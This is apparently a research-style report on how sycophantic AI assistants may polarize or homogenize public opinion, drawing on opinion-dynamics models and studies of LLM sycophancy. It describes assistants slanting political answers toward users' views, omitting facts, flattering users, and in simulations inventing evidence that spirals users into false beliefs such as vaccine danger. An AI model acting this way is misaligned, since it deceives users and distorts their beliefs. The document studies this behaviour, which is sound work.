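# Sycophantic AI Assistants and the Polarization or Homogenization of Public Opinion

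## Sycophancy, polarization and models of opinion change

Sycophancy in an AI assistant is the tendency to shift an answer toward what the user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence supports. Many people now take advice from such assistants. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) puts ChatGPT alone at 1 billion weekly users. Sycophancy in a few products could therefore change opinions across a whole society. It could drive people apart by confirming each of them in a different view, draw them together because so many consult the same few models, or make no noticeable difference. The subject belongs to both AI research and opinion dynamics, an older field in which sociologists, mathematicians and physicists study how people's views change in response to one another.

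### What counts as sycophancy

Suppose a newspaper reports that after stricter air-quality standards took effect, new investment in renewable energy rose by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs rose by 12%. Two people paste the report into an assistant and ask for its opinion. One adds that regulation always strangles honest businesses, and the other adds that clean air is worth any price. The assistant is being sycophantic if it emphasizes the compliance costs to the first person and the investment to the second, since both gave it the same report.

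The news item comes from Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026). *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* ran this comparison on 13 language models with 450 such items. A panel of three models, two of them from among the 13, scored every answer from −10 (strongly left-leaning) to +10 (strongly right-leaning). Swapping a left-leaning user opinion for a right-leaning one moved the answers of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by 10.3 points, about half the scale, and those of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B by 1.1 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 moved 5.2 points the other way, leaning left for users on the right and right for users on the left. Much of the shift came from omission. The share of answers that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28% once the user had stated a view.

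All 13 models also adjusted to users who had stated no opinion. When the prompt gave only a label for the user's political type, such as "Committed Conservatives", they leaned toward the position they associated with that type. Kimi K2.5, which had moved against stated opinions, shifted by 15.8 points when given only labels. An assistant that remembers who its users are could therefore tailor its political answers to people who never mention politics. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because human ratings of 100 answers correlated only moderately (0.63) with the judging models' ratings.

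The definition includes the words "beyond what the evidence supports" because users also supply information. If a user mentions that two local mills have closed, it is reasonable for the assistant to take the costs more seriously. *BASIL* (2025) separates reasonable shifts from sycophantic ones with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It counts the part of a shift that the rule warrants as rational and the rest as sycophancy. Fu and colleagues avoided the problem because their opinions without identity labels argued only from facts already in the news item, and so gave the model no new information.

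They also compared answers with each other rather than with the truth, because a political question often has no agreed right answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) names this as the central difficulty in measuring sycophancy. Other researchers use the word more broadly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that apply it to accepting false claims, taking the user's side in a personal quarrel, supporting the user's politics and leaving a question's framing unchallenged. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) concludes that such differences limit comparison between studies. For public opinion, the relevant sense is close to what *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) calls perspective sycophancy, the excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint, which a model that overpraises a user's work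 may or may not show.

### Polarization, extremity, homogenization and hostility

"Polarization" here means growth in the distance between people's opinions. One can measure that distance by the variance (the average squared distance from the mean opinion) or by the gap between the average opinions of two opposed groups. Extremity is how far a person's opinion lies from the middle of the scale. Homogenization is a decrease in the variety of opinions in a population, wherever on the scale the shared view lies.

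An example with six people is enough to distinguish these. Each person has an opinion on a policy, scored from −10 (strongly against) to +10 (strongly for). Three oppose the policy and three support it. At the start, each camp has one member with an extreme opinion and two moderates.

| | Opinions | Variance | Gap between camps | Average extremity | Different opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −9, −2, −1, 1, 2, 9 | 28.7 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
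| Camps loosen | −10, −2, 0, 0, 2, 10 | 34.7 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Camps close ranks | −5, −5, −5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Moderate consensus | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extreme consensus | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

When the camps loosen, the variance rises although the gap between them and the extremity stay the same. When the camps close ranks, opinions within each camp become much more alike, and the variance falls even though the gap grows. A researcher who measured the variance would then report convergence, while one who compared the two camps would report polarization, and both would be right about the same six people. People tend to forget the case of extreme consensus, in which the population has homogenized completely and the average person is twice as far from the middle as before.

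In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) find agreement only on when polarization is greatest and when it is least. It is greatest when two equal camps sit at opposite ends of the scale, and least when everyone holds the same opinion, whatever that opinion is. For the cases in between, they offer a rough dividing line. They divide the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by its largest possible value and compare the result with 0.577, the figure for opinions spread evenly over the scale. The six people start at 0.54. Their figure rises to 0.59 when opinions within each camp spread out. When they converge, it falls to 0.50, which is on the consensus side of the line even though the opinions visibly form two blocs.

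The table does not include hostility between camps, which political scientists call affective polarization and measure by asking how warmly people feel toward their own group and toward the other. Two parties can differ by a point on taxes and still loathe each other. The term "group polarization" in the older psychological literature can also mislead, because it means that the members of a discussion group all move further in the direction they already leaned. In this report's terms, that is a rise in extremity, which may leave the distance between the members unchanged.

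### Three rules for changing one's mind

An opinion dynamics model is a rule for how each person's opinion changes in response to others. Researchers apply the rule repeatedly to find the long-run pattern of opinion. Three such rules recur in the literature.

**DeGroot averaging.** In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person replaces their opinion, at every step, with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, including their own:

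xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight i gives to j's opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, work through an example with three people in a chain. Ann weights herself and Ben equally, Carl weights himself and Ben equally, and Ben weights all three equally. Suppose Ann starts at −7, Ben at 7 and Carl at 0. Their opinions are 0, 0 and 3.5 after one step, and 0, about 1.2 and 1.75 after two. All three converge to 1, although their starting opinions average 0. Because Ben is in the middle of the chain, his starting opinion has a weight of 3/7 in the outcome, while Ann's and Carl's have 2/7 each.

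Consensus is hard to avoid under this rule. As long as everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, the group reaches consensus whenever at least one person's opinion can spread to everybody else through a chain of listeners. If only one source speaks to everyone and never changes its view, the whole population therefore ends up agreeing with it. Two such sources that disagree prevent the group from ever reaching consensus, and someone who gives equal weight to both settles halfway between them.

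In 1964, the psychologist Robert Abelson was troubled that so many plausible models of opinion change ended in universal agreement, which real societies do not reach. He asked "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" that studies of divided communities had found.

**Friedkin–Johnsen.** One answer is that people never quite let go of where they began. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen gave the initial opinion a permanent share in every update:

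xᵢ(t+1) = λ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The number λ is stubbornness, the weight a person keeps on their initial opinion. (Starnini and colleagues, like Proskurnikov and Tempo, use λ for the opposite quantity, susceptibility, which is 1 − λ here.) Let Ann start at −6 and Ben at +6, with each listening equally to both and λ = 0.5. Their average is 0. Ann moves to −3, halfway between that average and her initial opinion, and Ben moves to +3. The average is still 0, so further steps change nothing. In this example the final gap is λ times the initial gap of 12 points, which gives 6 points when λ is 0.5, 1.2 points when λ is 0.1, and no gap when λ is 0 and the rule becomes DeGroot's.

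Proskurnikov and Tempo show the same thing in a group of four with opinions −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, where the third person never changes opinion. If the other three are not stubborn at all, everyone converges on 0.6. If each gives their initial view between 21% and 29% of the weight, they move toward 0.6 but remain visibly apart. This model has better empirical support than most because experimenters have validated it on small and medium-sized groups, though nobody has validated it on a nation.

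**Bounded confidence.** A second answer to Abelson is that people ignore views too far from their own. In the version by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, each person takes the plain average of all opinions within a distance ε of theirs, and disregards the rest:

xᵢ(t+1) = the average of every xⱼ(t) for which |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

Suppose Ann's opinion is at −6, Ben's at −4 and Carl's at 5, and each person hears only opinions within ε of their own. If ε = 3, Ann and Ben hear each other and meet at −5, while Carl hears nobody and stays at 5, so the two groups remain apart. If ε = 10, Ann and Carl still start out of each other's range, but Ben is in range of both. He draws them close enough that by the second step all three agree, at about −2.1. Whether a society splits can therefore depend on the people in the middle.

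The outcome can also depend on details that seem minor. Starnini and colleagues report that when a very large population starts with evenly spread opinions and everyone can hear everyone else, consensus under the Hegselmann–Krause rule requires an ε of about a fifth of the scale. In a related model, where people meet in random pairs, consensus requires an ε of half the scale.

All three rules form new opinions by averaging existing ones. They can preserve disagreement, but they cannot move anyone beyond the most extreme initial opinion. A model needs another mechanism to do that. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) mentions two candidates from later work: amplification, which produces extreme polarization, and repulsion, in which contact pushes people further apart. Starnini and colleagues describe a third, directional updating, in which any argument on the "for" side moves the listener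 toward "for", even if the listener already holds a stronger view than the argument expresses. There is little evidence for choosing among these mechanisms, and the same review calls the data sparse compared with the many models available.

### Divisive one by one, unifying together

The worry that sycophancy would polarize politics is older than most of the research on it. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) cited tests from 2022 in which models gave stereotypically left-wing replies to left-wing prompts and right-wing replies to right-wing ones. They inferred from these replies, without measurements of the effect on readers, that people's existing political affiliations might become more extreme as more of them relied on chatbots for searching and writing. They also feared that common misconceptions would become locked in because language models repeat them from their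 training text. This would expose everyone to the same errors, whereas sycophancy would expose each political camp to different ones.

An assistant can be sycophantic and still bring users' opinions closer together. For example, users at −8 and +8 might receive answers at −5 and +5. Each answer takes the user's side, so a reader would rightly call both sycophantic. But each is also milder than the user's own opinion, so if the users average the answers into their views, they move closer together. If the answers were −10 and +10, the same averaging would drive them apart. The two cases differ in the response slope, k, which is how far the answer moves when the user's opinion moves by one unit. It is 10/16, or about 0.6, in the first case and 20/16, or 1.25, in the second.

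The effect of an exact echo (k = 1) depends on how people update their opinions. Under averaging, hearing one's own opinion back changes nothing. Under directional updating, it makes a person's opinion more extreme, and Starnini and colleagues note that this is the only basic mechanism with that effect. Even under averaging, an echo may affect opinion across the population because it takes time away from talking with people who disagree.

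Because so many people use the same model, it could also make their opinions more alike. To the extent that it gives everyone the same answer, it resembles the single unchanging source in DeGroot's model, which eventually brings everyone to its own view. Intuition has not reliably predicted which effect is larger. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% expected AI advice to push people who leaned in opposite directions further apart, but in the experiment it drew them together.

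The effects feed into one another in a loop, which has five links:

1. A user reveals an opinion, the assistant's answer leans toward it, and the user's belief changes in response.
2. Users talk to other people, many of whom have consulted assistants of their own.
3. Whatever a widely used model's answers have in common reaches all of its users, including those who never meet.
4. Users rate answers and choose between competing assistants, and developers adjust how agreeable the next version is.
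5. Developers train that version on text its users have written, so its answers start from opinions that the earlier model helped to form.

Conversations can change opinions within a day, while ratings and retraining take effect only when a developer releases a new version.

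## One person and one assistant: when repeated agreement makes a belief more extreme

Agreement should change a belief only when it provides new information. Suppose Ann tells an assistant that she suspects a factory is polluting the river. She learns something about the factory if the assistant agrees because it has found a water test, but not if it agrees because she said so. The two replies may read the same, and their effect on her belief depends on how she treats them. Most models of the problem deal with yes-or-no claims. They represent a belief as a probability, and the belief becomes more extreme as the probability moves away from 50%.

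### Agreement mistaken for evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who treats every reply as independent evidence. In each round she names a hypothesis, choosing it with probability proportional to her confidence in it. The assistant replies with an example of what she would expect to see if that hypothesis were true, and she updates her beliefs using Bayes' rule. They prove that the average belief of many such users does not change.

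Suppose everyone in a large group gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, and 70% of them voice the claim to the assistant while 30% voice its opposite. Evidence supports the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. The assistant gives evidence for the claim to 60% of the users who voice it and 40% of those who voice its opposite, which is 54% of the group. These users' estimates rise to about 78%, the other 46% of users' estimates fall to about 61%, and the average is still 70%.

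Each user nevertheless becomes more certain as the rounds go on. In the long run, 70% of the group become sure of the claim and 30% become sure of its opposite, although they all began with the same moderate view and received no information about the world. A poll that recorded only the average would not show this change.

### A hundred rounds with a sycophantic chatbot

Real assistants do pass on some information. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, mix the two kinds of reply. Their subject is delusional spiraling, in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases. Each round of the model has four steps:

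1. The user voices an opinion, at random and in proportion to her belief. If she gives a claim a 60% chance, she asserts it 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately obtains two pieces of evidence. Each points toward the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. The chatbot does not know what the truth is.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability 1 − π it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if that means inventing it.
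4. The user updates by Bayes' rule. She is "naive" in that she believes the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Suppose vaccines are safe, and the user starts out 50% sure of this and mentions doubts about the flu shot. The day's evidence is a study that finds no link between vaccines and autism, and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either. A sycophantic one mentions the allergic reaction, or falsely states that the study did find a link. Each discouraging report multiplies her odds that vaccines are safe by 2/3, so she drops from 50% to 40%. That makes her more likely to voice doubts in the next round, and a second such report takes her to 31%. Once she has heard twelve more discouraging reports than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic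 spiral, and it happens even though the chatbot does not aim to convince her of anything.

They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π. With an impartial chatbot, about 0.7% of these conversations ended in a catastrophic spiral through bad luck alone. The rate was significantly higher at every other value they tried, including π = 0.1, and reached 50% at π = 1, where the replies no longer depend on the evidence. At π = 0.8, users all started at 50%, but some quickly became sure of the truth and others became sure of the falsehood. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, did less damage at every level, so invention alone does not explain the result.

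A user who is almost sure of a false belief voices it nearly every time. Sycophantic replies then always confirm it, and impartial ones do so 2/5 of the time, so the share of replies that confirm it is π + (1 − π) × 2/5. When π is above 1/6, this share exceeds one half and the belief sustains itself. Below that level, some users still reach 99% confidence in the false belief by chance, and the simulations count them, but later evidence tends to bring them back. At π = 0.5, a user who gives the truth less than a 40% chance drifts further from it on average. Two discouraging reports at the start are enough to push her below 40%.

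Whether real assistants exceed the 1/6 threshold depends on what counts as sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues give 50–70% as a rough estimate of π, the chance that a reply is chosen to please the user regardless of the truth, citing tests that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. Batista and Griffiths cite the same tests as showing that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The first figure is far above 1/6 and the second is just below it, though neither measures π exactly.

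### Truthful chatbots and informed users

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a remedy in which the sycophantic chatbot cannot invent evidence. It may report only true items, but it still chooses the one that best supports the user. Spirals became less common, but their rate still rose with π, and at π = 0.1 it was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

When the user voices the false belief, a truthful assistant can usually find an item that supports it. The chance that at least one of two items does so is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, compared with 40% for an item picked at random. By the same calculation as before, the false belief now sustains itself only when π exceeds 5/12, or about 42%. Truthfulness thus raises the threshold to two and a half times its earlier value, but this would not protect a naive user if the estimate of 50–70% for π were right.

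The other remedy is to warn the user. The informed user in the simulations knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but not how often this one is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and infers both π and the truth from the conversation. If the replies keep following her changes of opinion, she takes this as a sign of sycophancy and discounts what she hears. Her risk is much lower than the naive user's at every value of π. It is significantly above the level for an impartial chatbot when π is from 0.1 to 0.5, and declines from 0.6 upward because she soon detects a chatbot that is sycophantic so often. When the chatbot is also limited to true statements, her risk keeps rising with π. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect statistically when the chatbot selects facts than when it makes things up.

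The title's "even in ideal Bayesians" is correct, but probability theory keeps the informed user's risk low. Evidence that makes a falsehood look 99 times as likely as the truth must be rare when the truth generates the evidence. If all values of π really are equally likely, a user who starts at 50% can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over those values. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, citing OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a serious public health problem, but it would hardly change the variance of a country's opinions.

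### A slant that users can subtract

The theoretical model of Conlon and Schwardmann leads to nearly the opposite expectation. Two users lean in opposite directions on a question whose answer is a number, such as how much to invest. The assistant has a noisy signal s of the best answer. It is reluctant to misreport the signal but also inclined to please, and the compromise between the two is to shift the message by a fixed amount β in the direction of each user's leaning. Users who expect a shift of β̂ subtract it, and then average the result with their earlier opinion:

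new opinion = (1 − w) × old opinion + w × (message with the expected shift removed)

The weight w is larger when the user is unsure of her own view and smaller when the assistant's signal is noisy. Any part of the shift that the users did not expect is left in, and it pushes them apart by 2(β − β̂). The gap between them therefore changes by

w × [2(β − β̂) − initial gap]

Let Ann start at −4 and Ben at +4, a gap of 8. The assistant's signal is 1, and both users give it a weight of one half.

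| Shift in the message | Shift users expect | Messages to Ann and Ben | After subtraction | New opinions | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | −1.5 and 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 and 3 | 1 and 1 | −1.5 and 2.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 and 5 | −1 and 3 | −2.5 and 3.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 and 3 | −1 and 3 | −2.5 and 3.5 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | −7 and 9 | −5 and 7 | −4.5 and 5.5 | 10 |

If both users expect a shift of 2, they end up where an unbiased assistant would have taken them. If the assistant is more sycophantic than they expect, or if they naively expect no sycophancy, they still move closer together, but by less, unless the unexpected part of the shift is more than half the initial gap, which here means more than 4 points. In that case they move apart. This happens when the response slope k exceeds 1 for naive users, or when the slope that remains after correction exceeds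 1 for others.

Users can cancel the shift completely only if they know its exact value. In the full model they know its average but not its value for a particular assistant, and this uncertainty acts as extra noise. If it is equal to both the noise in the signal and the user's own uncertainty, w falls from one half to one third, and the gap in the example shrinks to 5.3 instead of 4. Unpredictable sycophancy therefore leaves users with less information even when they are right about it on average.

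The formula also gives a rough estimate of how close Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment came to producing divergence. If the standard assistant was exactly as sycophantic as people expected, the results for a deliberately more sycophantic version imply an unexpected shift of about 0.44 standard deviations, while divergence required 0.51. This estimate attributes the whole difference between the two versions to the shift, although the more sycophantic version also stated fewer facts.

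### Why the two models disagree

The two models differ mainly in what a sycophantic reply contains. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, it contains the assistant's entire signal, shifted by some amount, so a user who knows the amount can recover the signal. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a sycophantic reply replaces the evidence. A user who knows this can trust all replies less, but she can't recover what an impartial reply would have told her. An assistant that is always sycophantic, and known to be so, is harmless and informative in Conlon and Schwardmann's model. In Chandra and colleagues' model, such an assistant is harmless but useless if it is free to invent evidence.

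Repetition alone does not necessarily push users further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's users receive a single message, but one can extend the example to a long series of messages with fresh signals. If the true answer is 1 and the shift is 2, naive users settle at −1 and 3. They become quite certain of these wrong answers, but they are still closer together than when they started, because every message remains tied to the truth. In Chandra and colleagues' model, nothing in a sycophantic reply depends on what is true, so the replies do not tie the naive user's beliefs to the truth.

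The two papers also measure different things. Conlon and Schwardmann's model gives the average gap between people who began on opposite sides, while the simulations count individuals who began undecided and became certain of a falsehood. Both results can hold in the same population if most users move closer together and a few become certain of something false.

Which assumptions fit better probably depends on the question. An assistant has learned a good deal about the effects of a tax from sources other than the user, so a sycophantic answer is likely to be a slanted version of what it has learned. If a user asks whether her neighbour is spying on her, the assistant has little information beyond what she has said. Most opinions about public policy concern questions like the one about the tax, which favours Conlon and Schwardmann's model for questions of polarization.

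Their model, however, requires users to correct for sycophancy by about the right amount, and people can notice it without correcting for it. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who kept spiraling even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of user discussions and a loss of trust in 1.3%, while some users defended constant validation as good therapy. Experience may help, since opinions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment converged less among people who used AI less than once a week, as one would expect if they were more naive.

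### Beliefs with two resting points

A third group of models, from physics, leaves out the reasoning and describes only the forces on a belief. The belief is like a ball that rolls downhill until it comes to rest in a valley, or "well". In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), enough sycophancy turns a single valley into two, one around the accurate belief and one around the false one.

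The position of the ball is L, the logarithm of the user's odds that the false claim is true. It is 0 at 50%, positive if she leans toward the false claim and negative if she leans toward the truth. For a user with no prior leaning, it changes at the rate

dL/dt = gL − 2r sinh L

The term gL is the assistant's feedback, which pushes the belief further in the direction it already leans. Its strength g is the product of how strongly the assistant echoes the user and how much she responds to flattery, so there is no feedback if either is zero. The other term pulls her back toward indecision at a rate set by r. Near the middle, sinh L is almost equal to L, so the feedback is stronger than the pull back if g is above the critical level of 2r. Further out, sinh L grows much faster than L and the pull back is always stronger, so the belief settles at an intermediate confidence.

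With r = 0.5 the critical level is 1, and the equation gives these values:

| Feedback g | Confidence at which the belief rests | Steady push that removes the false well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | no false well |
| 1.1 | 68% | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 84% | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 90% | 0.90 |

Just above the critical level, the "delusional" state is only a mild leaning. For the belief to settle at 99%, the level Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic, g would have to be almost 11. Prior leanings also matter a great deal. If a user would settle at 60% in favour of the truth without an assistant, the false well appears only when g reaches about 1.7.

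Outside evidence enters the equation as a steady push toward the truth plus random noise. The strength of the push depends on how reliable the sources are and how much weight the user gives them. The last column of the table shows how strong the push must be to eliminate the false well, so that a belief stuck there moves to the accurate side. The required push almost triples between g = 1.5 and g = 2. Once the belief has crossed the middle, it stays in the accurate well even if the evidence stops. A weaker push can also succeed if the noise happens to carry the belief past the middle.

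All of this fails if the assistant chooses the evidence to suit the user. When it selects true sources in proportion to how strongly she already believes, those sources add to g. A user with g at 0.9, below the critical level, would cross it if such sources contributed another 0.2. Ghosh and colleagues agree with Chandra and colleagues that accurate citations are not sufficient protection. To test for sycophancy, Ghosh and colleagues suggest opening several separate conversations from a nearly neutral position, leaning slightly one way or the other, and seeing whether the assistant supplies conflicting evidence. The papers differ on informed users, but only because Ghosh and colleagues assume that an informed user's response to flattery is about zero, which switches off the feedback.

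### Teachers

People usually hear from others besides their assistant. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) connects many such users in a network, where each person's belief is also drawn toward their neighbours' beliefs. A few very well-connected people are "teachers", who ignore everyone else and move toward the truth at a constant speed, pulling their neighbours along. As the teachers advance, the false well becomes shallower until it disappears and the average opinion tips toward the truth. In simulated networks of 1,000 people, turning a small share of the best-connected ones into teachers was enough to bring the average out of the false belief.

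The paper also recommends spending a fixed budget on a few fast teachers rather than many slow ones. The proof applies only to teachers who themselves start deep in the false belief, past the population's tipping point. If the teachers are right from the start, as public health workers and schoolteachers normally would be, many slow ones are better under the same formula, because each additional teacher adds an accurate voice immediately.

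The main simulation also illustrates escape from a trap poorly. With its settings, opinion has only one stable point, at about 77% confidence in the false belief. The teachers move the population away from that point, and people would drift back if the teachers stopped. The teachers' own opinions never settle, because their certainty grows without limit for as long as the simulation runs.

### Which parameters anyone has measured

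Ghosh and colleagues chose the parameters in the two-well models without fitting them to data. These are the strength of the feedback, the pull toward indecision, the weight of outside sources, the noise, the influence of neighbours and the speed of the teachers. The critical level g = 2r is therefore a property of the equation, and nobody knows whether a typical user falls above or below it. Chandra and colleagues also picked their values by hand, apart from the rough estimate of π, and report that the general pattern does not depend much on these values.

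Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this effect in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. They analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much each endorsement raised the log-odds that later messages would do the same, and how quickly the effect faded.

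| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns of the person or chatbot influenced) | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that disappeared almost immediately, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest cumulatively, because once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

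Neither Chandra and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues include this last kind of influence, since their chatbots respond only to the user's current opinion and the available evidence. It could make a spiral harder to stop than in their models, because the chatbot would still defend what it said earlier when the user began to doubt. Praise was also common in such conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user.

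These estimates cannot simply replace the invented parameters. They describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed, and human raters agreed only moderately on which messages endorsed a delusion. The order of messages shows that some kinds of message predicted others, but establishing that chatbots caused the beliefs would require an experiment. Most importantly, the 19 people came mostly from a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots. Nobody has made comparable estimates for ordinary users discussing politics.

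## Many people who consult assistants and also talk to one another: conditions for polarization

People who consult an assistant also talk to friends, relatives and colleagues. Those conversations usually moderate their views, since few people know only those who agree with them. An assistant can therefore keep people's opinions further apart without exaggerating them, by replacing conversations with people who disagree. To work out when this happens, one can add assistants to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person repeatedly averages the opinions they hear with their own initial opinion, which keeps a fixed weight. The result follows from the standard model by a few lines of algebra and does not come from a published paper.

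### Adding assistants to the model

Each person now listens to other people and to an assistant:

xᵢ(t+1) = λ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) [ (1 − a) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + a (ν + k(xᵢ(t) − ν)) ]

As before, λ is stubbornness. The use share a is the fraction of outside influence that comes from the assistant. The assistant's answer depends on the response slope k and the neutral point ν, which is the opinion the assistant leaves unchanged. If ν is 0 and k is 0.5, a user whose opinion is 6 gets an answer of 3. Everyone has the same λ and a, and any two people influence each other equally.

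Suppose half the population starts at −2 and half at +2, on a scale from −10 to +10. Stubbornness is 0.3, and 80% of each person's acquaintances are on their own side. Someone at +2 then hears an average opinion of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2 from her acquaintances. The ratio of this average to her own opinion, 0.6, is the neighbour similarity, μ.

Golub and Jackson (2008) show in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* that, for two large groups of equal size, μ is the share of a person's contacts on her own side minus the share on the other. The number of contacts doesn't affect μ, so someone with nine friends on her side and one on the other has the same μ, 0.8, as someone with eighteen and two.

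Without assistants, the camp that started at +2 settles where x = 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.6x, which is 1.03. The other camp settles at −1.03, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.07, or 0.52 of its initial size. In general, the remaining fraction is

λ / (1 − (1 − λ)μ)

With assistants, and with ν at 0, what she hears from outside changes from μx to (1 − a)μx + akx. The rest of the calculation is the same, and the remaining fraction becomes

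λ / (1 − (1 − λ)[(1 − a)μ + ak])

Real populations disagree in more complicated patterns than two camps. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, solve the standard model by splitting any such pattern into independent parts, each of which keeps its shape and only changes in size. The same method works here if we apply the formula to each part separately, using that part's own μ. The paper measures polarization by the sum of squared distances from the mean, so if a part grows by a factor of 1.23, its contribution to that sum grows by a factor of 1.51.

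*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest published model. In it, an AI rewrites people's posts to one another rather than answering their questions. The AI pulls each post toward a neutral point with a slope m below 1, so a listener hears mμx instead of μx. Such editing can only reduce disagreement, whereas an assistant that answers users directly can increase it, because its answer follows the user's own opinion rather than those of her acquaintances.

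### How sycophantic the assistant has to be

The table gives the results for the two camps when a fifth of outside influence comes from assistants (a = 0.2). The last column shows how far the population's average opinion ends up from ν, as a multiple of its initial distance.

| Response slope k | Gap between camps, relative to its initial size | Distance of the average from ν, relative to its initial size |
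|---|---|---|
| No assistants | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.88 |
| 2.6 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 15 |
| 4 | 2.88 | grows without limit |
| 5 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Disagreement is greater with assistants than without them when k is above μ (here 0.6), meaning that the assistant agrees with users more than their acquaintances do. Stubbornness and the use share affect how much disagreement increases, but not whether it does. At k = 0.8, every answer is milder than the user's own opinion (with ν at 0), but the camps still end up further apart than if users had talked only to other people.

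*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that sycophantic chatbots validated users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more than other people who judged the same situations did. This finding is relevant but does not establish that k exceeds μ, because it measures validation rather than a slope, and because μ describes a user's own acquaintances, who are more likely than strangers to share her views.

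Disagreement grows beyond its initial size only if (1 − a)μ + ak is above 1. This requires an assistant that exaggerates users' opinions, and the less people use it, the more it must exaggerate. For example, k must be above 2.6 when a = 0.2, but only above 1.4 when a = 0.5. An assistant that exactly echoes its users (k = 1) cannot push disagreement past its initial size at any level of use. If people stopped talking to each other and listened only to such an assistant, they would lose the moderating effect of conversation, but the camps would stay at −2 and +2.

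Surveys could still record rising polarization after assistants arrive. In the model, people who have been talking to one another for years are already at −1.03 and +1.03 by then. If the assistants are exact echoes, the gap grows from 2.07 to 2.29 points, or by about 11%, but the two camps remain much closer together than their members' initial opinions were.

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, prove that DeGroot averaging never increases disagreement between people who influence each other, even if they associate almost entirely with their own side. Associating with like-minded people only slows convergence. Polarization therefore requires something that exaggerates opinions, and in this model only an assistant with k above 1 does that.

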